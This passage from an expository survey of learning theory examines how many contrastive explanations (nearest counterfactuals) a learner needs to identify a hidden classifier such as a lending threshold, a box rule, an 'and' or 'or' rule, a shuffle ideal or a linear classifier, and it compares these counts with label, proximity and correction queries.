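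A learner with proximity queries can also find a nearest contrast by binary search. Suppose the other inputs lie at *s* different distances from *x*. The learner sorts these distances and uses the middle one as the query radius. If the oracle returns a contrast, the nearest one lies at that distance or closer. If not, it lies further away or does not exist. Repeating this on the remaining distances takes log₂(*s* + 1) queries, rounded up, because the learner must distinguish *s* distances and the case in which no contrast exists. (Mansouri and colleagues give the factor as log *s* rounded up, which would be zero when *s* is 1, although the learner still needs one query to check whether a contrast exists.) For strings of 20 bits, *s* is 20, so five proximity queries can replace each minimum-distance query.

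The gap is therefore modest for bit strings, but it is unbounded when distances vary continuously. For example, a single nearest contrast gives the bank's lending limit exactly, whereas proximity queries only approximate it and take about as many questions as repeatedly halving the range with labels alone.

### Contrast sets that reveal too much or too little

The protocol does not require a contrast to be near the query, or even to have a different label. Without some restriction on contrast sets, the oracle can encode the target model in its choice of contrast.

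For example, the first bank has 20 possible rules if gaining a job, savings or a guarantor never hurts an applicant. The eight applicants form 28 pairs, so each rule can have its own pair. The learner and the oracle agree in advance on these pairs and on an order for the applicants. When the learner asks about an applicant, the oracle returns the first member of the true rule's pair at or after that applicant in the order. The learner starts by asking about the first applicant and receives one member of the pair. It then asks about the applicant just after that member and receives the other. Two queries identify the rule, while label queries need at least five.

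Mansouri and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which each concept has a finite set of inputs as its code. If the inputs and the concepts each form an infinite list, every concept can have its own single input as its code, so one query is enough to identify any concept in the class.

The count of two reflects only the length of the code. The returned applicants need not resemble the one the learner asked about, and they explain nothing about her. The number of queries measures what explanations convey only if the contrast sets come from a relation between inputs that does not depend on the answer, such as the Hamming distance. Someone could still tailor a distance to a particular class so that its contrasts reveal more than they naturally would, but a lower bound based on self-directed learning limits what any distance can achieve.

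The discrete metric is the opposite extreme. It sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1, as the l-infinity distance does for strings of bits, so a contrast implies no further labels. If the learner submits 000 to one of the eight "and" rules, the oracle may return 111, which leaves seven possible rules, compared with one under the Hamming distance.

No distance is harder for the learner than the discrete metric. It allows the oracle to return any contrast that another distance would allow, so a learner that succeeds under the discrete metric succeeds under every distance.

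Mansouri and colleagues also compare a learner that receives these least informative contrasts with one that can ask for the label of an input, for some input with label 1, or for some input with label 0. If the second learner needs *N* requests in the worst case, the first, which uses contrast queries under the discrete metric, needs at least *N* − 2 and at most *N*.

The upper limit holds because a contrast query can replace any of the three requests. It returns a label, and the query and its contrast together provide one input with each label. For the lower limit, suppose that some strategy needs *q* contrast queries. A learner without contrasts can follow the same strategy by first requesting and storing one input with label 1 and one with label 0. It then requests the label of each input that the strategy submits, and treats the stored input with the opposite label as the contrast. The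 oracle could have given the same replies, since all differently labelled inputs are equally near. This takes *q* + 2 requests in total.

A learner can still gain a great deal from two examples. With Angluin's single-string concepts on *n* bits, one contrast query replaces up to 2ⁿ − 1 label queries under any distance, because the hidden string is the only input with label 1. For the "and" rules, however, the learner already knows that 111 has label 1, and that 000 has label 0 unless every input has label 1, so it gains almost nothing if the oracle keeps returning these two strings as contrasts.

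### Counterexamples, corrections and program synthesis

Angluin's learners must cope with any counterexample, so they cannot infer anything from which one the oracle chooses. In *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, Ibarra and Jiang (1988) studied oracles that must choose in a particular way. Their learner uses equivalence queries to identify a language, which is a set of strings.

A regular language is one that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise. No method can learn regular languages efficiently from arbitrary counterexamples, and Ibarra and Jiang showed that always receiving the shortest counterexample does not make the problem easier. Efficient learning becomes possible when the learner always receives the first counterexample in lexicographic order. The oracle can choose among counterexamples that tie for shortest, but lexicographic order fully determines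 its answer, much like the earlier rule of always changing the leftmost feature. Shortest counterexamples are enough for pattern languages, each of which contains the strings produced by filling in the variables of a fixed template.

Hans Simon, who helped develop the contrast-query model, had worked on this problem earlier. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Smallest Counterexamples* reduced the number of counterexamples needed to learn a machine with *n* states and an alphabet of *k* letters from *kn*³ to less than *kn*². With ten states and two letters, the number falls from 2,000 to fewer than 200.

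Correction queries are closer to contrast queries, because the learner asks about a single string. The inspiration was the way adults correct children who are learning to speak. Becerra-Bonache, Bibire and Dediu, in *Learning DFA from Corrections*, have the teacher return the smallest ending that would turn the learner's string into a string of the language. Suppose the letters are *a* and *b*, the learner asks about *a*, and the teacher returns the ending *bb*. If endings are ordered by length and then alphabetically, the learner knows that *abb* is in the language and that *a*, *aa*, *ab*, *aaa*, *aab* and *aba* are not. It also knows in advance that the correction for *ab* would be *b*. Savings of this kind let Becerra-Bonache and colleagues reduce the number of queries considerably compared with an algorithm of Angluin's that uses plain label queries. (Both algorithms use equivalence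 queries as well.)

Other correction queries use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. In *Learning Balls of Strings with Correction Queries*, the oracle answers a query about a string outside the language with a nearby string inside it. Tîrnăucă showed in *A Note on the Relationship between Different Types of Correction Queries* that a learner can find a nearest correction with label queries alone, by asking about every string one edit away, then two edits away, and so on until it gets a "yes". A learner can therefore use label queries to eventually identify any class of languages that it could identify with nearest corrections.

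Contrast queries can still save a very large number of questions. Tîrnăucă's example is again the language with a single string. In the example with 20 bits and a contrast five steps away, the same outward search would take at least 6,197 label queries to establish what one contrast query shows.

Jain and Kinber (2007) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *One-shot Learners Using Negative Counterexamples and Nearest Positive Examples*. Their inputs are positive integers, and a learner that gets a "no" for the number *x* also receives the first member of the language in the sequence *x* − 1, *x* + 1, *x* − 2, *x* + 2 and so on. They proved that a learner with these nearest examples can learn some classes that cannot be learned from label queries, even together with a list of everything in the language.

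The two results differ because Jain and Kinber let the learner ask only about numbers that belong to at least one candidate language. They note that if it could ask about any number, label queries would give it all the positive and negative data, and nearest examples would add power only where the language might be empty. They also studied a teacher that returns only examples no larger than the query, since the nearest one might be too large for the teacher to provide. This limit plays a similar role to the radius in the proximity model.

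A learner receives corrections of this sort only for strings outside the language. Mansouri and colleagues provide contrasts for both labels, so an applicant whose loan the bank approved would also see the smallest change that would have led to a refusal.

Their main motivation comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one piece of software proposes a program and another, the verifier, looks for an input on which the program fails. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, stress that designing a good oracle is part of the solution in synthesis, whereas query learning takes the oracle as given.

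A designer can, for instance, make the verifier check short inputs before long ones. Suppose the goal is a program that sorts lists, and the verifier first finds a failure on a list of three numbers. The proposed program must then sort all shorter lists correctly, so the synthesiser can discard every other candidate that gives a different output on any of them. The program's outputs on these shorter lists are again implied labels, and here the learner is justified in using them.

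Jha and Seshia also found that, with infinitely many possible programs, a synthesiser that receives smallest counterexamples can eventually find the right program for exactly the same classes as one that receives arbitrary counterexamples, whether or not its memory is limited. As with Tîrnăucă's corrections, the advantage of a nearest or smallest reply must therefore be speed, but this result does not address how many counterexamples the search takes. For finite classes, they prove that the synthesiser needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher who knows the answer needs to be able to single out any program in the class.

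### When the learner does not know how the oracle chooses

Someone who receives an explanation from a bank is in a weaker position than a synthesiser because she usually does not know which distance the bank's software minimises, how it breaks ties, or whether it searches long enough to find a nearest contrast.

A learner that wrongly assumes a contrast is a nearest one can eliminate the true rule. Suppose the true rule on three bits is *x*₁, and the software answers the query 000 with 110 because it stops at the first contrast it finds. A learner that takes 110 to be a nearest contrast will discard *x*₁ and be certain that the rule is "*x*₁ and *x*₂". A learner that uses only the labels of 000 and 110 keeps three rules, including the true one.

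The cautious learner treats the reply as a weak contrast, which could be any input with a different label. The theorem about the discrete metric covers this case. A learner that doesn't know how the oracle chooses contrasts gains no more from them than it would from label queries plus one example of each label.

Mansouri and colleagues accept that assuming perfect knowledge of the contrast sets is often unrealistic. Besides pointing to program synthesis, they suggest that the framework could be adapted to a learner whose idea of the contrast set is only close to the oracle's. Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues have since studied the related problem of contrasts that are not exactly nearest. Mansouri and colleagues also argue that any lower bound on the number of queries for a learner that knows the contrast sets applies to one that does not, because the informed learner could always ignore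 what it knows.

This defends only the lower bounds; the upper bounds do not carry over. One query is enough to identify an "and" rule only if the learner knows that the contrast is nearest and under which distance. But a bank that wants to protect its model needs to worry about the informed learner, since a competitor may find out which explanation software the bank uses, and with it the distance. The upper bounds show how few explanations such a competitor might need, while the lower bounds hold for any competitor, informed or not.

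## Which rules do one or a few contrasts identify?

For several simple classes of rules, a learner that knows which distance the oracle uses needs only one or two contrasts to identify the rule exactly. The bank's secret lending limit, which ten label queries only locate to within a thousandth, is the easiest case. If the limit is 0.3 and the learner asks about a loan of 0.5, the contrast is 0.3, so one query is enough. Mansouri and colleagues note that any query would do, because the contrast is always the limit itself. (If the limit is 1, the bank approves every amount, and the oracle's reply that no contrast exists shows this.)

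In the proximity model, where the learner names a radius, contrasts help much less. Suppose the learner asks about 0.5 with radius 0.25. The label shows which side of 0.5 the limit is on, and the presence or absence of a contrast shows whether the limit is within 0.25 of the query. The contrast itself may add no further information, since the oracle can return the input at the edge of the radius. Each query therefore cuts the remaining interval to a quarter at best, and the learner needs five queries to locate the limit to within one part in a thousand. The number of queries still grows in proportion to log(1/ε), as it does with labels alone.

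The single contrast is enough only because it is exact. Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues suggest that exact contrasts may make learning trivial, and they study an oracle that returns approximate ones. If the query is at distance *d* from the boundary, the oracle may return any differently labelled input within *f*(*d*) of the nearest contrast, where *f* sets the permitted error. For example, with *f*(*d*) = *d*², a limit of 0.3 and a query of 0.5, *d* is 0.2, so the oracle may return any amount from 0.26 to 0.3. If it returns 0.27, the limit must be at least 0.27, because the bank approves that amount. The limit must also be at most about 0.307, because if it were higher, 0.27 would be outside the permitted error.

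If the learner always asks about the midpoint, the remaining interval has length at most 0.13 after one query, 0.004 after two and 0.000004 after three. Approximate contrasts of this quality narrow the interval far faster than labels do, although no number of them is guaranteed to identify the limit exactly.

### Boxes

A box rule gives each numeric feature a lower and an upper limit and approves an input when every feature is within its limits. Suppose a bank scales loan amount and term to run from 0 to 1, and lends only amounts between 0.2 and 0.6 for terms between 0.3 and 0.9. With amount on the horizontal axis and term on the vertical axis, the approved loans form a rectangle with its lower-left corner at (0.2, 0.3) and its upper-right corner at (0.6, 0.9).

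The learner first asks about (0, 0). Every approved loan has an amount of at least 0.2 and a term of at least 0.3, so the nearest one under the l1 distance is the lower corner. The learner then asks about (1, 1) and gets the upper corner. If the bank approves (0, 0) itself, that point is the lower corner, and if it approves (1, 1), that point is the upper corner.

These two queries work for any number of features *k*, because each contrast reveals *k* limits. One query is not enough, because the learner needs two different approved inputs to identify a box, and a query and its contrast provide only one.

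The choice of distance matters here. The l-infinity distance between two points is the largest difference in any single feature, so (0.3, 0.3) is as near to (0, 0) as the true corner is. The oracle can therefore return (0.3, 0.3), which leaves the lower limit on the amount unknown.

For labels alone, Mansouri and colleagues put the number of queries in proportion to *k* log(1/ε). That is roughly how many queries the learner needs to find the limits by halving once it has an approved input. Finding an approved input can take many more. With a single feature, as long as the oracle keeps answering 0, the approved interval could lie in any gap between the amounts the learner has tried. Ruling out every interval longer than ε takes about 1/ε queries, or a thousand for ε = 0.001. Contrasts make this search unnecessary too.

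With proximity queries, the learner can approximate each corner by a binary search on the radius. If an approved input's l1 distance from (0, …, 0) exceeds the lower corner's by at most ε/2, the input lies within ε/2 of that corner, because none of its coordinates is smaller than the corner's. For 20 features and an error of one in a hundred, about 13 queries per corner are enough.

### "And" rules and "or" rules

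A single contrast query about the all-zeros input identifies any "and" rule on *m* bits, just as it identified any of the eight rules on three bits. Suppose the true rule on five bits is "*x*₂ and *x*₅". The learner asks about 00000 and receives label 0 with the contrast 01001. The contrast has 1s in exactly the positions the rule lists, so only one of the 32 rules remains. For the always-yes rule, which lists no positions, the learner receives label 1 and no contrast, which identifies that rule too.

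With labels alone, the learner can switch off one feature at a time by asking about 01111, 10111, 11011, 11101 and 11110. The second and fifth get label 0, which shows that features 2 and 5 are on the list. In general this takes *m* queries, and no method can guarantee fewer in the worst case, because there are 2ᵐ rules and each label gives at most one bit of information.

In the proximity model, the learner can find the nearest contrast to the all-0s string by binary search over the radii. In the five-bit example, radius 3 might return 01101, radius 1 returns nothing, and radius 2 returns 01001. The search takes about log₂ *m* queries for *m* features. With 1,000 features, the learner needs ten proximity queries, compared with 1,000 label queries or one nearest contrast. Mansouri and colleagues prove that the number of proximity queries must grow at least logarithmically with *m*, because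 the oracle can always give a reply that leaves about a third of the undecided features undecided.

The saving is much larger when a rule may also require some features to be 0, as in "*x*₂ and not *x*₄". Each feature then must be 1, must be 0, or does not matter, which gives 3⁵ = 243 rules on five bits. One contrast query cannot distinguish them all, because it has at most 64 possible replies. Each reply gives one of two labels, along with either one of the 31 other strings or a statement that no contrast exists.

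Two queries are enough. The nearest contrast to 00000 changes exactly the features that have to be 1, and the nearest contrast to 11111 changes exactly those that have to be 0. (If 11111 already has label 1, no feature has to be 0, and the learner can ignore that contrast. The same applies to 00000.)

Learning these rules from labels alone takes 2ᵐ − 1 queries, as Angluin showed. The reason is that a rule can mention every feature. For example, "not *x*₁ and *x*₂ and not *x*₃ and not *x*₄ and *x*₅" gives label 1 to 01001 and to nothing else. The class therefore includes every single-string concept, and those alone already require that many label queries. With 20 features, two contrasts replace more than a million label queries. (A conference poster by Mansouri and colleagues lists only *m* label queries for these rules, but that figure is right only when no feature has to be 0.)

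An "or" rule gives label 0 only when all its conditions fail. Swapping the two labels therefore turns it into an "and" rule with the opposite conditions, and the same two queries identify it.

Two queries are still enough when the rule could be either an "and" rule or an "or" rule. Mansouri and colleagues' learner runs two procedures at once, one for each possibility. Both procedures query the same two strings, all 0s and all 1s, so running them together requires no extra queries.

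| True rule | Reply to 00000 | Reply to 11111 |
|---|---|---|
| always 1 | label 1, no contrast | label 1, no contrast |
| always 0 | label 0, no contrast | label 0, no contrast |
| *x*₂ | label 0, contrast 01000 | label 1, contrast 10111 |
| *x*₂ and *x*₅ | label 0, contrast 01001 | label 1, contrast 10111 or 11110 |
| *x*₂ or *x*₅ | label 0, contrast 01000 or 00001 | label 1, contrast 10110 |
| *x*₂ and not *x*₄ | label 0, contrast 01000 | label 0, contrast 11101 |
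| *x*₂ or not *x*₄ | label 1, contrast 00010 | label 1, contrast 10111 |

Suppose the true rule is "*x*₂ or *x*₅" and the oracle answers the first query with 01000. Under the "and" procedure, this reply implies that *x*₂ is the only feature that has to be 1, so the contrast for 11111 should be one step away. The oracle instead returns 10110, which is two steps away. No "and" rule fits both replies, so the learner abandons that procedure and keeps the result of the other. If the true rule is "*x*₂ and *x*₅", the first contrast is two steps away from the query, which rules out every "or" rule that gives 00000 label 0.

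The two procedures give the same answer when the rule has a single condition, since such a rule belongs to both classes. The two constant rules can be identified because they have no contrast. With proximity queries, a binary search can replace each of the two contrast queries, so ten queries are enough for 20 features.

### What the easy classes have in common

For each of these classes, there are one or two inputs whose nearest contrasts give the rule's parameters. For a threshold rule, the contrast is the threshold itself. For a box, the two contrasts are the two corners that define it. For an "and" rule without negations, the contrast to the all-0s string has 1s in exactly the positions the rule requires to be 1.

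There must also be enough possible replies to distinguish the rules. There are 2ᵐ "and" rules without negations over m features, and the query 00…0 has 2ᵐ possible replies, one for each rule. But the oracle may not use all the possible replies. If it can answer most queries by changing the same single feature, its replies reveal little, which is why contrasts barely help with parity rules or with a slightly altered version of the "and" rules.

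Contrasts can also reveal more when a competitor chooses the queries. Real applicants rarely answer "no" to every question, and the contrast to a typical application may mention only one feature of the rule. But a competitor can invent one applicant who answers "no" to everything and another who answers "yes" to everything. If the bank uses an "and" or an "or" rule and its software explains both decisions with nearest contrasts, those two contrasts reveal the whole rule. Limiting each customer to a few explanations would not prevent this.

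### Rules about words

Contrasts can also identify rules for inputs of varying length. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles, 2026) studies rules that depend on whether an input contains certain letters in a certain order.

A word contains *aab* as a scattered subword if it has an *a*, a later *a* and a still later *b*, with or without other letters in between. For example, *cabacb* contains *aab*, but *abba* does not, because no *b* follows its second *a*. The shuffle ideal generated by *aab* is the set of all words that contain *aab* in this sense. A shuffle ideal may have several generators, and it then includes every word that contains at least one of them. No generator contains another, since the longer one would be redundant.

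Even shuffle ideals with one generator are hard to learn from random examples. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2013), in *On the Learnability of Shuffle Ideals*, proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can reliably find an approximately correct generator for every distribution of examples. They also showed that an efficient method for predicting the labels without finding a generator would break the RSA cryptosystem. The difficulty is computational, because the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the generator.

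One contrast query avoids this difficulty. The learner asks about the empty word, which does not contain the generator. The nearest word in the language is the shortest one, which is the generator itself. This works under the edit distance and under any distance that always treats words closer in length as nearer.

Labels alone are also enough to identify one generator, but they take more queries. Suppose the alphabet is {*a*, *b*} and the generator is *aab*. The learner asks about *ab*, then *abab*, and so on until it gets label 1, which must happen eventually because *n* copies of *ab* contain every word of *n* letters. Here *ab* gets 0 and *abab* gets 1. The learner then tries deleting letters one at a time and keeps each deletion that leaves the label at 1. It rejects *bab*, which gets 0, and keeps *aab*, which gets 1. It stops there because deleting any letter from *aab* gives *ab* or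 *aa*, which both get 0. This takes five queries, and the number grows polynomially with the length of the generator, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it.

In another of Mousawi and colleagues' examples, the learner can identify the language with contrasts but not with labels alone. The learner knows that the language either is empty or contains all words of length at least *n*, for some unknown *n*. If the language is empty, every label query gets the answer 0, and the learner must eventually stop and conclude that it is empty. But if the longest query had 50 letters, the language of all words with at least 51 letters would have produced the same answers, and the learner would have wrongly concluded that it was empty too.

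With contrasts, the learner asks about the empty word. If the label is 1, then *n* is 0. If the label is 0 and there is no contrast, the language is empty. Otherwise, under a distance that ranks words by length, the contrast has exactly *n* letters. Under other distances, the contrast may be longer, but its length is still an upper limit for *n*. If it has 1,000 letters, the learner can find *n* by binary search with ten more queries.

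Label queries fail here because the language may be empty. If the learner knew it was not, it could ask about longer and longer words until it got a "yes". This fits the earlier results, in which label queries can replace nearest corrections as long as a correction exists.

### Searching for several generators

Identifying a shuffle ideal with several generators takes more than one contrast, because the shortest word in the language reveals only one generator. Mousawi and colleagues give an efficient method for when all generators have the same length. Their method uses a distance that compares words by length first, and words of equal length by how far apart they are in alphabetical order.

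The learner first asks about the empty word and gets one generator, which has the same length as all the others. A word of this length belongs to the language only if it is a generator, so the learner now has to find every word with label 1 in an alphabetical list of the words of this length. The known generators divide the list into gaps, and the learner asks about the middle word of each gap.

- If the label is 1, the middle word is a new generator.
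- If the label is 0 and the contrast is a word the learner didn't know, the contrast is a new generator.
- If the label is 0 and the contrast is a known generator, every word nearer to the middle has label 0. This clears the whole gap, except perhaps for one word at its edge that is exactly as far from the middle as the contrast. One more query settles that word.

Suppose the generators are *aabb* and *bbaa*. The 16 words of four letters are numbered 0 to 15 in alphabetical order, so the generators are at positions 3 and 12. The search might go as follows.

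| Query | Contrast | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | *aabb* (3) | All generators have four letters, and 3 is one of them |
| *aaab* (1) | *aabb* (3) | No generator at 0–2 |
| *baba* (10) | *bbaa* (12) | 12 is a generator |
| *baaa* (8) | *bbaa* (12) | No generator at 5–11; position 4 is still open |
| *abaa* (4) | *aabb* (3) | No generator at 4 |
| *bbba* (14) | *bbaa* (12) | No generator at 13–15 |

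Six contrasts have identified one of 65,535 possible sets of four-letter generators. For *g* generators, Mousawi and colleagues bound the number of queries in each round, and these bounds add up to at most (*g* + 1)², regardless of word length. With ten generators of 20 letters each, 121 contrasts are enough to search a list of more than a million words. It is an open question whether a polynomial number of label queries could do the same.

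The method also works when the generators' lengths differ by at most a fixed amount. The learner finds the shortest generators first, then searches each greater length in turn, skipping words it already knows are in the language.

The number of gaps can become unmanageable when the difference in length is larger. Suppose the learner has found a ten-letter generator that uses both *a* and *b*, and next searches the 20-letter words. The words that contain the generator are scattered through the list and divide it into 92,379 gaps.

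Some simple classes cannot be learned from contrasts at all. One is the class of all shuffle ideals with one or two generators of any length. Suppose the true rule is "contains an *a*". The oracle can answer the empty word with *a* and every other query with a contrast of the same length. The learner must eventually stop and name the rule. If its longest query had 50 letters, all the replies also fit the rule "contains an *a* or at least 51 *b*s", so it cannot tell which rule is true. Mousawi and colleagues prove this for the edit distance and for every distance that ranks words by length.

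This class is hard because the learner never knows whether a second generator exists. If it knows that there are exactly two, a polynomial number of label queries is enough. For example, once the learner has found the generator *ab*, it can query words such as *bbbaaa*, which does not contain *ab* but contains every word of up to three letters that avoids *ab*. It tries longer words of this form until one gets label 1. That word must contain the second generator, which the learner finds by deleting letters.

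Identifying a rule with exactly three generators can again take too many label queries. Suppose the alphabet is {*a*, *b*} and the learner already knows two of the generators, a word of eleven *a*s and a word of eleven *b*s. The third has ten *a*s and ten *b*s in an unknown order. There are 184,756 possible orders, and each label query rules out at most one.

Contrasts under the alphabetical distance do no better in this example. If the learner asks about a wrong order, the oracle can return the word that differs only in its last letter. That word is next to the query in the list and has eleven copies of one letter, so it belongs to the language whatever the third generator is. If the learner asks about a word that has label 1 because of a known generator, the oracle can return a wrong order as the contrast, which again rules out only that order.

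Equivalence queries overcome both difficulties. The learner proposes the generators it has found so far. Any counterexample contains a missing generator, which the learner finds by deleting letters from the counterexample. Mousawi and colleagues show that a polynomial number of equivalence and label queries identifies every shuffle ideal.

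## How many contrasts identify a linear classifier?

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Otto and colleagues point out that banks often use models this simple because regulators expect them to document and explain their decisions. Logistic regression is also a linear classifier, because the probability it computes from the total passes a given level exactly when the total passes a cut-off.

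Suppose a bank measures an applicant's income (*x*₁) and debt (*x*₂) in units of £10,000 above or below the average, and approves her when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ 3. The line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3 is the boundary between approvals and refusals. With *p* features, the boundary is a hyperplane, the generalisation of this line to *p* dimensions. Only the ratios between the *p* weights and the cut-off matter, so the learner has *p* unknown numbers to find.

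### One contrast under the straight-line distance

An applicant at (3, 0) earns £30,000 more than average and has average debt. Her total is 6, so the bank approves her. Under the l2 distance, her nearest contrast is (1.8, 0.6), which means an income £12,000 lower and a debt £6,000 higher. (As with the lending limit, this contrast is a point that the refused inputs approach, and the bank itself still just approves it.)

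Every input nearer to her than the contrast has her label. A disc around (3, 0) therefore reaches the boundary at (1.8, 0.6) without crossing it, and a line that touches a circle is perpendicular to the radius at that point. The radius here is the step from the applicant to her contrast, (−1.2, 0.6). The boundary must be the line through (1.8, 0.6) at right angles to this step:

−1.2*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂ = −1.2 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = −1.8.

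Dividing by −0.6 gives 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3. The applicant's label shows which side of the line the bank approves, so one contrast query identifies the whole rule.

The same argument works for any number of features. With a thousand features, the step has a thousand components, which equal the weights up to a common factor. One reply can provide this much information because it consists of a thousand exact numbers.

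The method fails if the applicant lies exactly on the boundary, because her contrast is then herself and there is no step to measure. A randomly drawn applicant almost never lies there, but a strict worst-case count must include this case. Any *p* inputs lie on some common hyperplane, so the oracle could reply *p* times that the query is on the boundary, and the learner would still not know which side the bank approves. The learner can find out with one more query, off that hyperplane. The worst-case contrast complexity is therefore *p* + 1, although a single query is enough for practically every applicant.

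Otto and colleagues also assume that features can take any value. If incomes and debts have fixed limits, the perpendicular from an input may meet the boundary outside those limits, and the nearest contrast is then somewhere else. When the possible inputs fill a ball, the learner can avoid this problem by asking about the centre, because the perpendicular from the centre meets the boundary inside the ball whenever the boundary crosses the ball.

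### Distances with corners

If distance is measured differently, the inputs within a given distance of the applicant form a different shape, but the boundary still touches this shape at the contrast without cutting into it. If the shape is smooth, only one hyperplane can do that, so one contrast is again enough. If the contrast is at a corner, many hyperplanes can, just as a ruler can pivot around the corner of a box, and one contrast is not enough.

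Otto and colleagues make this precise for distances that come from a norm, a function *f* that gives every step *s* a length *f*(*s*). A subgradient of *f* at *s* is a vector *v* with

*f*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*s*) + *v*·(*z* − *s*) for every step *z*,

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. They prove that the classifier's weights, suitably scaled, always form a subgradient of the norm at the step from the query to its contrast. Where the norm is differentiable, its gradient is the only subgradient, so the step determines the weights.

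The gradient of the l2 norm points along the step, which gives the perpendicular rule again. The l4 norm is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers, and its gradient is proportional to the cubes of the step's components. So a step of (−2, 1) means the weights are in the ratio −8 to 1 under l4, but −2 to 1 under l2. One contrast is enough in both cases if the learner knows which distance the explainer uses.

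Under the l-infinity distance, the inputs within distance 1 of (3, 0) form a square, and the decision boundary touches it at the corner (2, 1). The subgradients at the step (−1, 1) are the vectors (−*t*, 1 − *t*) with *t* between 0 and 1. The true weights correspond to *t* = 2/3, but every other value of *t* in this range also fits the reply. The learner finds out that income does not count against an applicant and debt does not count in her favour, but not how much either one matters.

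With the l1 distance, contrasts leave out different information. The nearest contrast to (3, 0) is now (1.5, 0), because changing income moves the total faster than changing debt. An l1 contrast changes only the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value, unless several weights tie for largest. This contrast therefore shows that a unit of income matters at least as much as a unit of debt, but not whether debt helps or hurts.

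Otto and colleagues show that the best direction for a step is the same for every query, except that it reverses on the other side of the boundary. Asking about other applicants therefore reveals no new direction, but each new contrast gives another point on the boundary, and *p* points in general position determine a hyperplane.

In their example, which uses the bank's line and the l-infinity distance, the query (3, 0) returns (2, 1) and the query (−1, 1) returns (1, −1). If the unknown boundary is *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ = *b*, the two contrasts give

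2*a*₁ + *a*₂ = *b* and *a*₁ − *a*₂ = *b*.

The scale is free, so the learner can set *b* = 1. Adding the equations gives 3*a*₁ = 2, so *a*₁ = 2/3 and *a*₂ = −1/3. Multiplying by 3 recovers 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3. (The paper prints the second weight without its minus sign.)

The general method of Otto and colleagues takes *p* + 1 contrasts. The learner uses one query to find the direction of the steps, then asks about *p* inputs that span the space and include that direction. If early queries fall on the boundary, the method can take up to 2*p* − 1 contrasts.

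The worked example needed only two contrasts for two features because the contrast that revealed the direction was also a point on the boundary. Similarly, *p* contrasts are enough to fix the hyperplane for any number of features *p*. The learner starts from a query off the boundary and shifts each later query in a new direction, independent of the earlier shifts and of the common step. If ties let the oracle vary the direction of the step, the learner can recompute each contrast along the original direction, since it knows how long the step should be. For l1 and l-infinity, fewer than *p* contrasts are not enough in general, because each supplies one equation and there are *p* unknowns.

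Otto and colleagues conclude that a distance with corners protects a linear model better. The protection is modest, because a competitor needs 20 contrasts instead of one to identify a rule with 20 features.

### Contrasts with a safety margin

A refused applicant who makes exactly the changes needed to match her nearest contrast ends up on the boundary, where a small drop in income would make her lose the loan. A robust contrast avoids this because it is the nearest input for which every input within some margin ρ also has the new label.

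With the same line, l-infinity steps and a margin of 1 measured in the l1 distance, the query (3, 0) returns (4/3, 5/3) and the query (−1, 1) returns (5/3, −5/3). Their totals are 1 and 5, so each overshoots the cut-off of 3 by 2, which is the margin times the largest weight. A learner that knows the margin can allow for this. If it scales the weights so that the largest is 1 in size, the equations become

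(4*a*₁ + 5*a*₂)/3 = *b* − 1 and (5*a*₁ − 5*a*₂)/3 = *b* + 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *a*₁ − 10*a*₂ = 6. If the larger weight has size 1, then *a*₁ is either 1 or −1, but *a*₁ = −1 would mean that the bank refuses (3, 0). So *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = −1/2 and *b* = 3/2, which is the bank's rule again.

According to Otto and colleagues, robust contrasts double the number of questions. The learner needs one robust contrast and one label for a differentiable norm, and *p* + 1 of each otherwise. It needs the labels to know on which side of the boundary each query lies, because their contrast queries return only the contrast. When the reply includes the query's label, as in Mansouri and colleagues' model, the learner doesn't have to ask for it separately.

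If the norm is differentiable, the learner can find the boundary without the label. A robust contrast always lies on the far side of the boundary from the applicant, so the learner can find the boundary by moving back towards her by the margin. It still needs one label to find out which side the bank approves, as it does with ordinary contrasts.

Keeping the margin secret helps the bank only a little, because a fixed margin adds one unknown to the learner's equations and one more contrast supplies the missing equation. Robust contrasts from opposite sides overshoot the boundary by the same amount, so their midpoint lies on it. In the example, the midpoint is (1.5, 0), whose total is 3.

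### Contrasts that are only approximately nearest

A few contrasts can locate a threshold very closely, as in the example of the bank's lending limit. This is true even if the oracle of Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues misses the contrast nearest to each query by up to *f*(*d*), where *d* is the query's distance from the boundary.

For a threshold, their theorem gives the exact rate at which the remaining interval shrinks. Suppose the interval has length *r* and the learner queries its midpoint. The threshold lies between the query and the contrast, at distance *d* from the query and *e* from the contrast, with *e* ≤ *f*(*d*). The oracle reveals least by returning the far end of the interval, so that *d* + *e* = *r*/2. The length of the new interval is then the largest possible *e*, which is *f*(*d*) for the *d* that solves *d* + *f*(*d*) = *r*/2. No other query guarantees a shorter interval.

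With *f*(*d*) = *d*² and *r* = 1, the equation *d* + *d*² = 1/2 gives *d* = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366, so the new length is *d*² ≈ 0.134. Repeating the calculation gives the following lengths.

| Queries | Length with labels alone | Length with approximate contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0000039 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0000000000039 |

Halving the interval with label queries takes 18 queries to match three of these contrasts, and 38 to match four. Once the interval is short, each contrast reduces its length from L to about L²/4, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time. The number of contrasts needed for error ε therefore grows only like log log(1/ε).

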